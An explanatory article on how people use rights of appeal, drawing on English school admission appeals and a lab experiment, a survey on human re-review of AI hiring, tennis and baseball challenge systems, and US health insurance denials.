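For places starting in September 2024, parents lodged 37,289 appeals over secondary schools and 14,584 over primary schools, according to the Department for Education's *Admission appeals in England* (2025). Parents withdraw some appeals before the hearing, for example when a place comes up through the waiting list. Panels decided in the parents' favour in 19.9% of the 29,640 secondary appeals they heard and 17.7% of the 8,999 primary appeals. The department's figures for the following year show success rates of 19.5% for secondary schools and 15.0% for primary schools, the lowest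 since the series began in 2016. The department counts appeals as a share of all admissions, not of refusals, so its figures do not show what share of refused families appeal.

Under the national Appeals Code, parents can win in two ways. The panel must uphold an appeal if the child would have had a place had the school's admission rules been lawful and correctly applied. Otherwise, the panel weighs the family's reasons against the harm that one more pupil would do to the school. Northern Ireland allows only the first kind of appeal. A successful appeal adds a place at the school, so no other child loses one.

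Some parents think about appeals before they apply. Cerrone and colleagues quote a post on an admissions forum that advised a parent to rank the school she wanted above a safer one, because she could then appeal if it refused her. A right to appeal might therefore change what people ask for, and the size of this effect depends on the rule for assigning places based on rankings.

### Two ways to assign places

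Suppose Maya, Tom and Zoe are applying to three schools with one place each. Maya and Tom both like Northgate best, and Tom has priority there. Riverside is Zoe's first choice and Maya's second, and Maya has priority over Zoe there. Both girls rank Eastfield next after Riverside.

Under a rule called Immediate Acceptance, each school first considers only the pupils who ranked it first, and its offers to them are final. Northgate takes Tom and Riverside takes Zoe. Riverside, Maya's second choice, is full by the time it considers her, so she ends up at Eastfield even though she outranks Zoe at Riverside. She would have done better to rank Riverside first, even though it wasn't her real first choice.

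Under Deferred Acceptance, offers stay provisional until the end. Riverside first holds a place for Zoe. When Northgate turns Maya down, she applies to Riverside, which takes her and releases Zoe, who goes to Eastfield. Maya loses nothing by trying for Northgate first. Economists proved long ago that no pupil can gain by submitting a false ranking under this rule.

Now suppose pupils can appeal under strict review (Cerrone and colleagues call it the strict rule), where the panel upholds an appeal only if the school admitted someone with lower priority. Under Immediate Acceptance, Maya can rank the schools honestly, appeal against Riverside's refusal and win. Under Deferred Acceptance, nobody can win such an appeal, because the algorithm never refuses a pupil a place at a school that admits someone with lower priority.

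With appeals, Immediate Acceptance gives Tom and Zoe their first choices and Maya her second. Deferred Acceptance gives Tom and Maya the same schools but sends Zoe to Eastfield. Cerrone and colleagues prove more generally that, when each school ranks pupils without ties, Immediate Acceptance with strict review has at least one equilibrium (a set of rankings that no single pupil would want to change) in which everyone does at least as well as under honest Deferred Acceptance. Without appeals, everyone does at least as well under honest Deferred Acceptance as in any equilibrium of Immediate Acceptance. The theorem does not show that pupils will settle on the good equilibrium. In the example, the improvement also requires Riverside to teach two pupils with resources for one, while Eastfield's place stays empty.

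Under Immediate Acceptance, appeals remove some of the reasons for ranking a safer school first, but they don't make honest ranking the best strategy for everyone. If the panel also upholds some appeals from pupils without priority, pupils have another reason to be honest. A pupil refused by a school then has some chance of winning a place on appeal, and she gives up that chance if she ranks another school first.

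### What happened when people could appeal

Cerrone and colleagues tested these predictions with 1,022 participants at the University of Essex. Each person played ten games, in which seven people acted as pupils competing for six places, two at each of three schools. Players knew everyone's true preferences and every school's priorities, but not the others' submitted rankings. A first-choice place earned 15 points, a second choice 10 and a third choice 5, while players without a place earned nothing. Each point was worth 5p, so the best and worst results in a game differed by 75p. The researchers paid participants for two games picked at random.

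The researchers randomly placed people under one of the two assignment rules, combined with no appeals, strict review or probabilistic review. Under probabilistic review, appeals that would succeed under strict review still succeeded, and every other appeal had a 10% chance of succeeding. To appeal, people only had to complete a short typing task. People played only with others in their session and affected one another's choices, so the experiment has 59 independent groups.

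In the results table, "average choice" runs from 1 for a first choice to 4 for no place, so lower is better. A violation occurs when a school refuses someone and takes a person with lower priority. A game is sound if it has no violations and no empty place that somebody wanted. The last two columns are based on the rankings people submitted.

| Assignment rule | Review | Truthful rankings | Average choice | Violations per game | Sound games |
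|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate Acceptance | None | 28% | 2.33 | 0.84 | 37% |
| Immediate Acceptance | Strict | 39% | 2.06 | 0.33 | 71% |
| Immediate Acceptance | Probabilistic | 39% | 2.04 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Deferred Acceptance | None | 29% | 2.74 | 0 | 100% |
| Deferred Acceptance | Strict | 32% | 2.74 | 0 | 100% |
| Deferred Acceptance | Probabilistic | 33% | 2.61 | 0.31 | 65% |

Under Immediate Acceptance, the share of truthful rankings rose from 28% to 39% with either kind of review, while under Deferred Acceptance it rose by only three or four percentage points. The evidence for the rise under Immediate Acceptance is firm for probabilistic review but weaker for strict review. In a cautious test that treats each session as one observation, a difference at least as large as the one seen with strict review would occur about 12% of the time if strict review had no effect.

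Few people were honest under Deferred Acceptance, even though honesty can't hurt there, but over 90% of their false rankings made no difference to the place they got. Under Immediate Acceptance, almost two-thirds of false rankings did make a difference, and about 60% of those left the person worse off. People were trying to game the rule and mostly doing it badly, so giving up was often in their own interest.

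Strict review improved the average result under Immediate Acceptance by 0.27 positions on people's own lists. About 60% of that gain (0.16) appeared in the initial assignment, before the computer had decided any appeals. Every version of the game had six school places at that stage, so this part of the gain must have come from changes in how people ranked the schools. The remaining 0.11 came from successful appeals, partly because they added places. The share of people left without a school halved, from 14% to 7%, only because some schools took more pupils than they had room for.

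The 60% figure measures when the gain appeared. It does not neatly separate the effect of honest rankings from that of successful appeals, because people ranked differently when they expected to be able to appeal. Still, an analyst who counted only successful appeals would have missed more than half of the benefit.

The gain under Immediate Acceptance probably has little relevance to English families today, because England's 2007 School Admissions Code banned "first preference first" arrangements, the English form of that rule. Pathak and Sönmez analyse this reform in *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England* (2013). The small changes under Deferred Acceptance are likely to be a better guide. Neither result applies easily to someone like the Colorado householder, who has no list to rank. Her closest equivalent might be to include a doubtful item in her claim because she knows she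 can ask for a review.

### Good claims unfiled and hopeless ones filed

Under Immediate Acceptance with strict review, participants had 233 opportunities to file an appeal that was certain to succeed and would have improved their result. They took 166 and passed up 67, or about three in ten. They also filed 465 appeals that had no chance of succeeding. The overturn rate for these two groups of filed appeals was about 26%. An outsider could easily mistake that low rate for a sign that everyone with a decent case had already appealed.

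Under Deferred Acceptance with strict review, where every appeal was bound to fail, participants appealed at 1,083 of 1,845 opportunities (59%). They appealed 71% of the time when they were certain to win, though the two rates come from different versions of the game. The gap is much smaller than in the hypothetical insurance example, where 30% of wrongly refused claimants appealed and about 2% of the others did.

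Cerrone and colleagues also estimated what led people to appeal when they had the opportunity, holding other features of the case constant. Having a valid priority claim made people only 7 percentage points more likely to appeal. Being left without any school, rather than getting a second choice, made them about 21 points more likely to appeal. People responded to what they stood to gain and only weakly to their chance of winning.

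Appealing took only a few seconds of typing, so anyone who wasn't sure of losing might as well try. This probably explains many of the hopeless appeals, but it can't explain why people didn't make appeals that were sure to succeed. They may not have recognised these opportunities, because they couldn't see the others' rankings and had to work out from the priorities whether a school had passed them over for someone it should have ranked lower.

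English parents also bring appeals with very poor prospects. Grammar schools are state schools that select pupils by examination. Buckinghamshire Council's *Results of school admission appeals 2025* shows that all 38 appeals for first-year grammar places failed when the child had not qualified and had not gone through a selection review. Of the 131 appeals for unqualified children who had been through that review, 4 succeeded, compared with 41 of 144 appeals for places at the county's upper schools. These parents may have known the odds. If a family values a grammar school place highly, a 3% chance can justify a free appeal.

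### How the standard of review changed the results

Under Immediate Acceptance, strict review cut violations from 0.84 to 0.33 per game and created almost no wasted places. Most of the remaining violations persisted because nobody appealed against them. When the researchers recalculated the results as if everyone had filed every worthwhile appeal, violations fell to 0.04 per game and the share of sound games rose to 94%.

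Probabilistic review also helped under Immediate Acceptance, though a little less cleanly. Under Deferred Acceptance, it damaged sound assignments, and the share of games with sound assignments fell from 100% to 65%. A participant with no valid claim can win by luck and move to the school she prefers. Participants with higher priority whom that school refused then have a legitimate complaint, and her old place may stand empty while someone else wants it.

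Yet people got better places on average under this rule, 2.61 compared with 2.74, because each lucky appeal added a place without taking anything from anyone else. Whether that makes granting appeals at random a good thing depends on how much one cares about treating like cases alike and on who pays for the extra places, since the players paid nothing for them.

The 10% lottery is a crude substitute for the judgement English panels exercise. A panel that finds a place near a hospital for a child with a heart condition may be correcting something the admission rules overlooked. The experiment is evidence about noisy review and doesn't show that informed discretion would do the same damage.

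Real panels seem somewhat noisy. In 2024/25, panels upheld 39 of 41 secondary appeals in Sunderland and none of 58 in Westminster, although Westminster's panels upheld 8 of 12 primary appeals. Differences between cases could explain much of this. But Cerrone and colleagues also surveyed 94 panel members. One question described a school that used distance to choose between applicants, but refused a child living 925 metres away and admitted another living 1,050 metres away. This looks like the sort of mistake that a panel must correct. Of the 75 who answered, 33 thought the appeal likely to succeed, 5 thought it unlikely and 37 found it hard to say. The respondents were volunteers from seven local authorities, so the proportions may not hold for panels in general.

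The standard of review may also affect who appeals. English law limits infant classes to 30 pupils with few exceptions, which leaves panels less room to uphold an appeal. In 2024/25, 9.7% of infant appeals succeeded, compared with 28.3% for older primary classes. Parents lodged appeals equal to 1.3% of infant admissions and 4.6% of admissions to the older classes. This is consistent with parents considering their chances before they appeal. But schools may also refuse older children more often, and the Department for Education's figures can't be used to check whether they do.

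### What people say they want from an appeal

Other experiments have asked people which systems they would prefer, without giving them a decision to appeal. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) ran a conjoint experiment, showing 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asking which of each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems differed at random in who made the decision and in what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). They also differed in whether applicants could get an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, or a human re-review after a rejection, and in whether there was an independent bias audit. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one added to a system's chance of being chosen.

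Offering a re-review raised that chance by 16 percentage points. Offering an explanation added 13 points, as did the option of a human evaluation from the start, and the bias audit added 7. Having a human make the decision added 27 points, about the same as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

Job seekers valued a human re-review about as much when the software's error rate was 10% as when it was 30%. The value changed by just 0.1 of a point, with a margin of error of about two points either way, well inside the five-point limit that the researchers had set in advance for a negligible change. If applicants wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, the value should have risen, because a qualified applicant is three times as likely to need an appeal at the higher error rate. Job seekers also slightly preferred a human who saw every application to one who saw only those the software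 had passed. That preference did not grow with the error rate either, even though only a human who sees every application can notice a wrongful rejection.

Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that people value procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps because being able to answer back is a mark of respect. They note that their design can't establish the reason. People were told that a re-review was available but not how well it worked, and applicants may assume that a company with a bad system also runs bad appeals, which would offset the greater need for an appeal. People comparing two columns of features may also have favoured the one with more features without thinking about how they interact.

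Older experiments held accuracy fixed, so they could not separate the wish to correct errors from the wish to be heard. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) used a loan scenario. According to Wang and colleagues, people valued explanations and the chance to contest a decision, but adding a human supervisor did not affect how fair they thought the process was. Wang and colleagues also report that rejected borrowers in *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons and three co-authors, 2022) cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out.

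*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people prefer human reviewers to software partly because they expect a human to be easier to influence. In the paper's online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review. This would fit the job seekers' answers well. Someone who hopes to persuade a reviewer has a reason to appeal whether the first decision was right or wrong, so the error rate would matter little to her.

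### From stated preferences and small stakes to real appeals

The conjoint experiment measured how much people like having a right to appeal, and the school experiment measured how people used one. The job seekers rated re-review highly when it required nothing of them, while the Essex players did not file about three in ten of the appeals they were certain to win, either to avoid a little typing or because they didn't notice them. The experiments involved different people facing different problems, so comparing them can't show how many people who say they want an appeal would file one. But the comparison is reason enough not to use a survey to predict the appeal rate.

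Appealing in the Essex experiment was also unusually safe, because an appeal could improve a player's place but not worsen it. A benefit claimant may fear that a review will reduce the benefits she already receives, and a courier may not want to annoy the platform that gives him work. If so, people outside the experiment will leave more good cases unfiled than the players did.

The players also got their answers within the session. In England, by contrast, families learn in April which primary school their child has been given, and panels usually hear appeals for the first school year in June or July. Rochdale Borough Council's *Primary school admission appeals* warns that an appeal can mean a longer wait and more uncertainty for parents and their child. Some parents with good cases will settle for the school they have, and if the decision comes late, a child who has made friends there may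 not want to move.

Every player in the laboratory saw the result and the option to appeal. The 71% appeal rate in cases where an appeal was certain to win therefore describes only people who knew about the decision and were able to appeal it.

Players also could not hire anyone to help. A good adviser might spot a certain win that a parent would overlook and talk her out of a hopeless case, though an adviser paid per appeal has less reason to discourage one. Families differ in their access to such help, whereas the researchers assigned the roles in each game at random. Cerrone and colleagues cite a 2019 report by Hunt for the Education Policy Institute, which found that disadvantaged and minority pupils in England were less likely to get into a top-choice school through an appeal.

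## Limited challenges in tennis and baseball

Tennis and baseball reverse the householder's situation. A human official makes the decision, and a machine reviews it if a player asks. The machine's ruling is final, and each failed request uses up one of a small number of challenges.

Tennis and baseball still help explain who asks for review, because they offer what the school experiment and most official records lack. The players are professionals who often decide whether to challenge a call, with prize money or a season at stake. Analysts have camera records of the unchallenged calls, know how many challenges each side had left, and can work out how much each call mattered.

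Much about these challenge systems does not carry over to human review of automated decisions. These sports offer no evidence on human reviewers, who may defer to software, rush or favour their employer. The machine that reviews calls is also unusually accurate. Hawk-Eye, the tennis system, has a reported average error of 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of the width of a ball, and produces a result within half a minute. Either side may challenge, so somebody usually has a reason to contest a wrong call, which is not true of a wrongful insurance payment.

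### When a challenge is worth the risk

Tennis tournaments began to allow Hawk-Eye challenges in 2006, usually two or three per player in each set. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the challenge system that Major League Baseball introduced in 2026. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls send him to first base. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, and he must do it at once. Each team starts a game with two challenges. In both sports, a challenge is used up only if it fails.

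Suppose a reversal is worth *V* to a player, and a challenge saved for later is worth *L*. If her chance of success is *q*, challenging gains her *V* with probability *q* and loses her *L* with probability 1 − *q*. She should challenge when

*q* × *V* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

or, rearranged, when

*q* > *L* / (*V* + *L*)

*On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012) derived this rule for tennis, measuring *V* and *L* by the player's chance of winning the match. In baseball, the natural unit is the run. If a saved challenge is worth 0.1 runs and a reversal would be worth 0.3, a player needs only a 25% chance of success to justify a challenge. If the reversal would be worth 0.05 runs, he needs 67%, so a player who is 60% sure that the umpire got such a call wrong should let it stand.

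Someone who files an ordinary appeal gives up the same amount whether it succeeds or fails. If that amount were 0.1, appealing the larger error would be worthwhile only with at least a 33% chance of success, and appealing the smaller one would never be worthwhile. When successful challenges are returned, small but obvious errors can still be worth challenging.

The value of a saved challenge, *L*, is an option value, which depends on the chance that a later call will deserve a challenge when the player has none left. If that chance is 50%, and a challenge would then be worth 0.2 runs on average, *L* is 0.1 runs. Abramitzky and colleagues give a rough idea of the odds in tennis. At the average challenged point, about 28 points remained in the set, and a player who lost her last challenge there had a 45% chance of facing at least one more close call that she couldn't contest. With six points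 remaining, the chance was 12%. At the very end of a set, *L* is zero, so any chance of success justifies a challenge.

Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, estimated *V* and *L* throughout a baseball game. They based *V* on the average number of runs teams go on to score from each situation. In the first inning with nobody out, a home batter who could gain 0.10 runs should be about 47% sure the call was wrong before challenging if his team has two challenges left, and 61% sure if it has one.

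Two of their real cases show how much the threshold can vary. Starling Marte of the Royals didn't challenge a called third strike that ended an inning with two runners on base, though public tracking data put the pitch outside the zone. A reversal would have gained 0.782 runs and a failed challenge would have lost 0.090, so a 10.3% chance of success was enough to justify a challenge. Nathaniel Lowe of the Reds successfully challenged the first pitch he saw with the bases empty. That reversal was worth 0.032 runs, so he should have been at least 72.6% sure to challenge, though we can't infer from his success that he was.

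### How well tennis players choose

Abramitzky and colleagues analysed 2,008 challenges from men's singles matches in 2006–2008, of which 38% succeeded. They had no data on unchallenged points, so they inferred how cautious players were from how often their challenges succeeded. Players who challenge only when they are nearly certain will win most of their challenges. The inference is valid only if close calls are about equally hard to judge at every stage of a match.

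Players made riskier challenges when more was at stake. They won 56% of their challenges when one player led a game 40–0 and the point mattered little, compared with 33% at 40–40. In tiebreaks, which decide a set, they won 27%, compared with 39% in ordinary games. They also won more often when they were down to their last challenge, which suggests that they used it more carefully.

To judge how close players came to the best strategy, Abramitzky and colleagues modelled a match as a series of independent points and worked backwards from the end to find the right threshold for challenging at each score. Using challenges perfectly would raise a player's chance of winning by about 1.6 percentage points on average. Players captured about 97% of that gain, although they challenged a little too rarely. If they had challenged as often but ignored the importance of the point, they would have captured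 about 75%.

The 97% figure depends on assumptions about how well players can tell good challenges from bad, one of which is based on just 37 challenges at the end of sets. Under other assumptions, the figure ranges from 89% to almost 100%. Players could also have done nearly as well with a simple rule of challenging every close call until they ran out of challenges, which suggests that *L* was usually small.

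If players did hold back, embarrassment is one possible reason. A BBC analyst recalled that the crowd sniggered when Marat Safin challenged a serve that had landed almost 40 cm inside the line. Commentators also tend to treat a high success rate as a sign of skill, though Abramitzky and colleagues point out that a player with a high rate may only be challenging the obvious mistakes.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) later supplied the missing data on unchallenged calls by matching the same challenge records with Hawk-Eye's measurements of where every ball landed in 28 of the tournaments. Among balls landing within 100 mm of a line, challenges corrected 34% of the wrong "in" calls and 22% of the wrong "out" calls, or about 28% of these errors overall. The rest went uncorrected even though players captured nearly all the benefit available to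 them.

The two findings are compatible. Some wrong calls did no harm because the player they went against won the point anyway, and others came at moments that hardly affected the match. Abramitzky and colleagues also compared players with an ideal player who sees no better than they do. *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis* (2008) attributes the vast majority of challenges to the limits of human eyesight. Players and line judges could both place a bounce to within about 40 mm, but line judges were more reliable, so when the two disagreed, the player was often wrong.

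### Baseball's first season

By 24 August 2026, baseball players had made 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games, and the system had overturned the umpire's call in 53.6% of them. That rate is well above the 38% in tennis, but the difference could be because baseball players are more cautious about challenging rather than because the calls are worse.

Lee and colleagues used tracking data to check calls that players did not challenge. When a call was wrong by one to three inches and a challenge was available, the batting side used it 19% to 30% of the time, depending on the distance, and the fielding side used it 31% to 65% of the time. Many clear errors therefore stood even though a team could have had them reversed without losing a challenge.

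Players don't see the tracking data before they decide whether to challenge. Lee and colleagues estimated the chance of an overturn in two ways, once from the pitch's exact position and once from the information available to players at the time. Challenges followed the second estimate much more closely. But players often let a call stand even when that information strongly favoured them.

Teams with one challenge left used it about as readily as teams with two, except when an overturn looked likely, when teams with two were somewhat readier to challenge. The comparison does not separate early innings from late ones, so it cannot establish whether teams undervalue their last challenge. Teams are more likely to be down to one challenge late in the game, when saving it is worth less, and this could largely offset any extra caution about using the last one.

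Pipping-Gamón and colleagues tested whether teams could have chosen their challenges better. They used games from the first half of the season to build a policy based on the threshold rule, allowing for how imprecisely players judge a pitch. They applied it to 983 later games, including all the calls that players had let stand. The table gives averages per game for both teams combined.

| | What players did | What the policy recommends |
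|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 4.59 | 6.14 |
| Overturn rate | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Successful challenges | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| Failed challenges | 2.08 | 3.45 |
| Runs recovered per success | 0.180 | 0.199 |
| Total runs recovered | 0.452 | 0.536 |

The policy recovers 18.5% more runs, even though it adds 1.37 failed challenges a game and only 0.18 successful ones. Most of the improvement comes from using challenges on calls that matter more. Ranking the two columns by overturn rate would favor the worse one, because the policy lowers that rate while recovering more runs.

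The gain is also small in absolute terms, about one run every twelve games. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues calculated it using the sequence of pitches that actually occurred, but a reversed call would have changed what came next, so the figures do not show how final scores would have differed. Players would also have only a moment to estimate the quantities that the policy compares. Teams could turn the policy into rough guidance, such as challenging almost any doubtful third strike with runners on base, but would probably get only part of the benefit.

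### How officials change their calls

The earlier theory predicts that a decider who expects appeals will adjust the first decision. Researchers can test this in tennis because Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. Almog and colleagues compared officials' original calls in 109 matches where players could not challenge with those in 589 matches where they could.

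Officials became more inclined to call close balls in when players could challenge calls. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher, on a base of about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside, the rate of wrong "out" calls was 4.1 points lower.

The likely reason is that having an "out" call overturned is more awkward for the official than having an "in" call overturned. When a ball is wrongly called in during a rally, a successful challenge normally settles the point. But a wrong "out" call stops play, so if it is overturned, the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. Challenges corrected a larger share of the wrong "in" calls than of the wrong "out" calls, yet wrong "in" calls became more common, so officials do not seem to have been avoiding the error that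 was more likely to be exposed.

Behaviour within matches fits this account. After a public reversal, officials shifted their calls away from the error they had just made, and the shift seems to have been larger after a wrong "out" call.

The evidence for the shift is reasonable but not overwhelming. The 4.1-point fall is too imprecise to establish anything on its own. The change just outside the line differs by 14.5 points from the average change up to 40 mm inside it, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.034). When Almog and colleagues kept only tournaments observed both with and without challenges, the gap shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

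Officials may also have made slightly fewer mistakes overall. Within 100 mm of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, but the standard error was 0.8 points, so there may have been no real change. Overall, there is no sign that they became careless because a machine would catch their errors. But on serves landing within 20 mm of a line, the hardest to judge, their error rate rose by 7.3 points.

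These shifts affect the value of review. For every 100 balls landing within 100 mm of a line, officials made 13.9 mistakes without challenges and 12.5 with them, and players' challenges reduced the 12.5 to 9.0. If officials had kept making their old mistakes, 10.2 would have remained after challenges, so a forecast based on their old behaviour would have overestimated the number of errors. But the same forecast would underestimate the harm from errors, and so overstate the value of review, if corrections have no downside and a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much damage as a wrong "out" call.

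When software makes the decisions, the people who set its thresholds may still be embarrassed by reversals. If reversals of one kind of error cause them more trouble, they have a reason to tolerate more errors of the other kind, and you can't detect that trade-off from the total number of errors.

Baseball umpires adjusted too, though briefly. After the system changed a called ball to a strike, umpires moved their boundary outwards on that edge of the zone for the rest of the game. After it changed a strike to a ball, they appeared to move the boundary inwards, but that result could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues could detect neither change by the start of the umpire's next game, although small lasting effects remain possible. They compared calls after successful challenges with calls after failed ones. Because players choose what to challenge, other differences between the two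 groups may explain part of the pattern.

A larger change took place across the whole season. Umpires called 33% to 51% fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone than the 2015–2025 average, depending on the type of pitch. They also treated established star batters and other batters more alike. The league also changed the definition of the strike zone in the same season. The old zone was three-dimensional, and its height depended on the batter's stance. The new one is a flat rectangle set by his measured height. Lee and colleagues measured every season against one fixed zone and adjusted for the new definition, but every umpire received the new zone and the challenge system together, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

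Challenges may also influence calls that nobody contests. Almog and colleagues cite work by Michopoulos and colleagues showing that umpires' thresholds can shift during a game when one side puts more pressure on them through challenges than the other. If that finding holds up, the side that challenges more readily could benefit on later calls without challenging them.

### What a cap does to accuracy

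None of these researchers compared the same matches with and without a cap, so the cap's effect on accuracy can only be inferred. The best clue is a benchmark that Pipping-Gamón and colleagues calculated for a team that always knows exactly where the pitch went. Such a team never loses a challenge, so it recovers all 1.347 runs a game that the two teams lose to wrong calls. Two challenges are therefore enough to correct every error that loses runs, provided that the players are never wrong. Real players recovered about a third of that total, and the recommended policy recovered 40%.

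The cap on challenges leaves some errors uncorrected because players are unsure which calls are wrong. Without a cap, and if nothing else discouraged challenges, players could challenge every call that had any chance of being wrong, and the machine would correct all the errors. But a game has about 146 pitches that players could challenge, and few spectators would sit through many more reviews. The cap saves time by making players skip calls they are unsure of and calls that matter little.

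The cap on challenges seems to work mostly by making players cautious, because they seldom run out. Only 219 of the 2,008 tennis challenges (11%) left the player with none for the rest of the set. Lee and colleagues' figures for baseball cover only moments when the team still had a challenge to use, and players let many errors stand even then. Raising the cap would help when a team has run out, and by lowering *L* it should encourage players to take more chances. It wouldn't help a player who never suspected the call was wrong.

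A tighter cap should have the opposite effect. Each saved challenge becomes more valuable, so players wait until they are surer the call is wrong. The overturn rate rises, but fewer errors are corrected.

Better information could help challengers correct more errors under the same cap. In South Korea's professional league, where the system calls every pitch, some teams use hand signals or a numbered board to tell players where earlier pitches crossed the zone. American players see the machine's ruling only on challenged pitches. For a person facing an automated decision, the equivalent would be a clear explanation of its grounds. Under a cap, someone who gets a vague explanation is less likely to spot an error and more likely to lose a challenge if she guesses.

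A cap on failed appeals would hardly affect the Colorado householder, though. She has one claim and no later decisions to save an appeal for, so her *L* is close to zero. The cap would matter to people who face many decisions from the same system, such as a courier contesting a series of deductions from his pay. He would have to let some doubtful deductions go, usually the small ones first.

### Who on the team decides

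In singles tennis, the player who challenges bears all the consequences of a failed challenge. Abramitzky and colleagues think this helps explain why the players did so well. They contrast the players with American football coaches, who often make fourth-down decisions that reduce their team's chance of winning, according to earlier research by Romer. One explanation is that coaches worry about how a failed gamble will look to their employers.

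Baseball players share their team's challenges. A batter's failed challenge uses up one that his catcher may need an inning later, and the manager can't make the decision for him. Suppose a failed challenge loses the team 0.1 runs. A batter who counts that full loss will challenge a call worth 0.3 runs if his chance of success is at least 25%. If he counts only half the loss, he will challenge at 14%. If he counts the full loss and minds the embarrassment of failing just as much, he will wait for 40%. So a shared allowance can produce too many challenges or too few, depending on whether players' disregard for the team's loss outweighs their fear of embarrassment.

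The evidence suggests that batters make too few challenges. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimate that fielding sides recovered 42% of the runs available to them from wrong calls, while batting sides recovered only 26%. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement under their policy comes from the batting side. Poor judgement of the pitch is unlikely to fully explain the batting sides' lower recovery. Batters may have a worse view, and their challenges followed the true position of the pitch less closely than those of pitchers and catchers, but the policy allows for this and still recovers a third more runs for batting sides than they recovered themselves.

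The same conflict would arise if a regulator let a hospital appeal insurers' decisions only until it had lost a fixed number of appeals across all its patients. A patient with a $200 bill and a fair case would want the hospital to appeal. The hospital would do better to save the attempt for a $20,000 bill, even if its chance of winning was much lower.

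## Appeals against health insurance denials

Like the Colorado householder, a patient in the United States whose health insurer refuses to pay for treatment faces a decision made with the help of software, and usually gets a fresh review only if someone asks for one. Regulators make many health insurers publish how often they refuse to pay and how often appeals succeed, so the records cover millions of consequential decisions. However, there is no independent check on which of the uncontested refusals were wrong.

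### Where software acts

An insurer can deny coverage before or after treatment. If it refuses prior authorisation, which is approval in advance, the patient has to wait, pay for the treatment herself or go without. An insurer can also deny a claim, which is a request for payment after treatment. The patient has already had the care by then, so the dispute is over who pays for it.

UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Cigna and Aetna have said that they never use AI to deny care. By the insurers' account, software approves straightforward requests and passes the rest to clinicians, and only a clinician can deny care.

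Stacie Sutter, of the medical billing company Ensemble Health Partners, told TechTarget that this is technically true, but objected that the software determines which requests a clinician will scrutinise. Suppose two doctors request the same scan for similar patients, and one leaves a field blank. The software approves the complete request and flags the other, so only the second patient can be refused, even if a clinician would have had the same doubts about both. Ensemble works for hospitals and doctors, who want insurers to pay, and Sutter gave no figures for how often this happens.

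A clinician who approves a batch of refusals without opening the files effectively leaves the decision to the software, and insurers do not publish how often this happens. A bill before Congress would make some insurers report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF also found that large insurers typically answer a standard request in about a day, and thinks automation is part of the reason. But most of those answers are approvals, so the speed is little evidence of whether clinicians or software make the refusals.

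Denials that no human has considered are more likely among claims, because a simple rule can reject a duplicate bill or one with missing information. In KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), administrative problems of this sort make up 25% of the reasons insurers gave for denying claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Only 5% of the reasons were that the care was not medically necessary, and 36% were listed as "other". Software may well have issued many of the administrative denials without human review, but insurers did not have to disclose this. None of the denial, appeal or overturn rates that follow separates automated decisions from human ones.

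### How often appeals succeed

The figures cover three kinds of private plan that the government pays for or regulates. Medicare Advantage plans are a private alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. Medicaid managed care plans cover people on low incomes. Marketplace plans, created by the Affordable Care Act (ACA), are for people who buy their own insurance. Employers' plans cover most working-age Americans but do not have to report denial rates.

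The table combines the two KFF analyses above with KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). All three use data that insurers or officials reported under the rules of the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). The 2025 rows cover only non-urgent requests to large insurers and exclude prescription drugs.

| Market and year | Type of decision | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
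|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Prior authorisation | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025 | Prior authorisation | 12% | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, 2025 | Prior authorisation | 14% | Not reported | 47% |
| ACA Marketplace, 2025 | Prior authorisation | 18% | Not reported | 43% |
| ACA Marketplace, 2024 | In-network claims | 19% | About 0.3% | 34% |
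| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | Prior authorisation | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |

Bloomberg News examined the 2025 reports of five large insurers and found that patients won about half of their appeals (Los Angeles Times, *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win*, 2026). Bloomberg did not weight its averages by membership, so a small plan counted as much as a large one. KFF weighted its averages by enrolment and included more insurers, but its results for the three markets, from 43% to 67%, are broadly similar to Bloomberg's.

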